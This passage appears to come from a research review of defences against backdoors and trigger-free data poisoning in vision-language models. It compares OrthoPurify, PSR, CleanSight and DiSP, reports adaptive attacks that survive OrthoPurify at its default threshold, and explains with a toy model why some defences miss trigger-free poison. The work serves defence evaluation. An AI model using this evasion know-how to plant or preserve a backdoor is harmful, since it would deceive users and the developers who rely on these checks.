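The defences worked well against triggers that cover the whole picture. DiSP cut a blended trigger's success from 93 to 0.5 per cent. The three teams in the table also tested a trigger that slightly warps the image and one that hides a different faint signal in every picture, with similar results. This is unsurprising for the repairs, which do not involve examining the trigger. It is more impressive for CleanSight and DiSP, and may be partly because both methods remove so many tokens.

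A much larger gap is in testing against backdoors whose answers vary with the picture. The three teams in the table trained their models to write the same sentence, "you have been hacked lol". Even TrojVLM, which keeps the rest of the answer, inserts this fixed phrase. Yang and colleagues tried a backdoor with three possible targets, but it chose among them at random, regardless of the picture. DiSP's test with dogs and boats comes closer, because the false object has to fit into a description of a particular scene. None of the four papers tested against Phantasia, which answers a hidden question about the user's picture. Such a backdoor uses much of the model's normal visual ability, so its weight changes and attention could look more like those of a clean model.

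Attackers who know the defence had mixed success. An attacker can try to evade OrthoPurify by adding a penalty during training that keeps the weight change close to the directions of a clean model. With the usual 50-degree threshold, the attack then still succeeded in 91 to 96 per cent of tests after the repair. Lowering the threshold to 20 degrees reduced the success rate to zero, but also lowered the captioning score by up to 8.5 points in cases where the backdoor worked. Yang and colleagues suggest that defenders use the lowest threshold that preserves accuracy. That is reasonable advice, but a buyer who relies on the default settings would still have a working backdoor.

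Liu and colleagues simulated the entire PSR repair during the attacker's training, to train a backdoor that could survive it. After the real repair, the attack worked in at most 2.9 per cent of tests. Three attacks designed to evade CleanSight's detector or its pruning had success rates of at most 7.4 per cent. Wan and colleagues' main experiments do not include an attacker who adapts to DiSP.

In each of these tests, the same people designed the defence and the attack on it, and an outsider might find a stronger attack. The papers on OrthoPurify, PSR and CleanSight also have two authors in common and share much of their experimental setup, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent studies would be.

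### Poison without a trigger

Shadowcast and the preference-tuning attack by Jian and Yang both make a model give wrong answers about ordinary photographs. All four defense papers assume that the attacker uses a trigger, and none reports a test against attacks that work without one.

CleanSight would have no unusual attention to detect. When a driver photographs a check-engine light, the model should attend to the light whether or not it then names it correctly. If the detector did flag the picture, pruning the most attended tokens would remove the light itself without correcting the model's mistaken association.

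DiSP would fail for a similar reason. It replaces suspicious answers with the model's own answers to a partly masked picture, on the assumption that the model behaves normally once the trigger is gone. But a model that has learned to confuse two dashboard lights makes that mistake even without a trigger, so its new answers could repeat the error across the rewritten training set.

The two repairs are more likely to work against trigger-free poison, because they examine the weights, which this poison also changes. OrthoPurify's success can depend on the defender's clean examples. In the two-weight model of the dashboard lights, five steps on poison changed the weights by about $(0.35, 3.19)$. If the clean examples all show low-fuel lights, clean training changes the weights along $(1, 0)$. The angle between the two changes is about 84 degrees, so OrthoPurify would remove the poison.

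If the clean examples show check-engine lights instead, clean training changes the weights along $(0, 1)$. This lowers the second weight, while the poison raises it, but OrthoPurify compares only the lines along which the weights move, not which way they move. The angle between the two lines is about 6 degrees, so OrthoPurify would keep the poison. Truthful pictures of the attacked subject are the best protection during training, but they would prevent this repair from removing the poison.

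A real model has many more directions, so the toy model cannot predict the outcome. PSR has another obstacle, because it repairs only the projector. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning also changed the language model through LoRA, and part of the false association may be there. A direct test would need little computing time, since the Shadowcast models are small and OrthoPurify takes less than a minute.

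Developers can find trigger-free poison by asking the model about ordinary, correctly labelled pictures of the targeted subject, whereas this test would miss a backdoor unless the pictures contained its trigger. General benchmarks are unlikely to include enough pictures of that subject, and the Shadowcast models' scores barely changed after poisoning. A company that builds a dashboard assistant can photograph every warning light and check the answers, but the developer of a general-purpose model would have to guess which subject an attacker had chosen.
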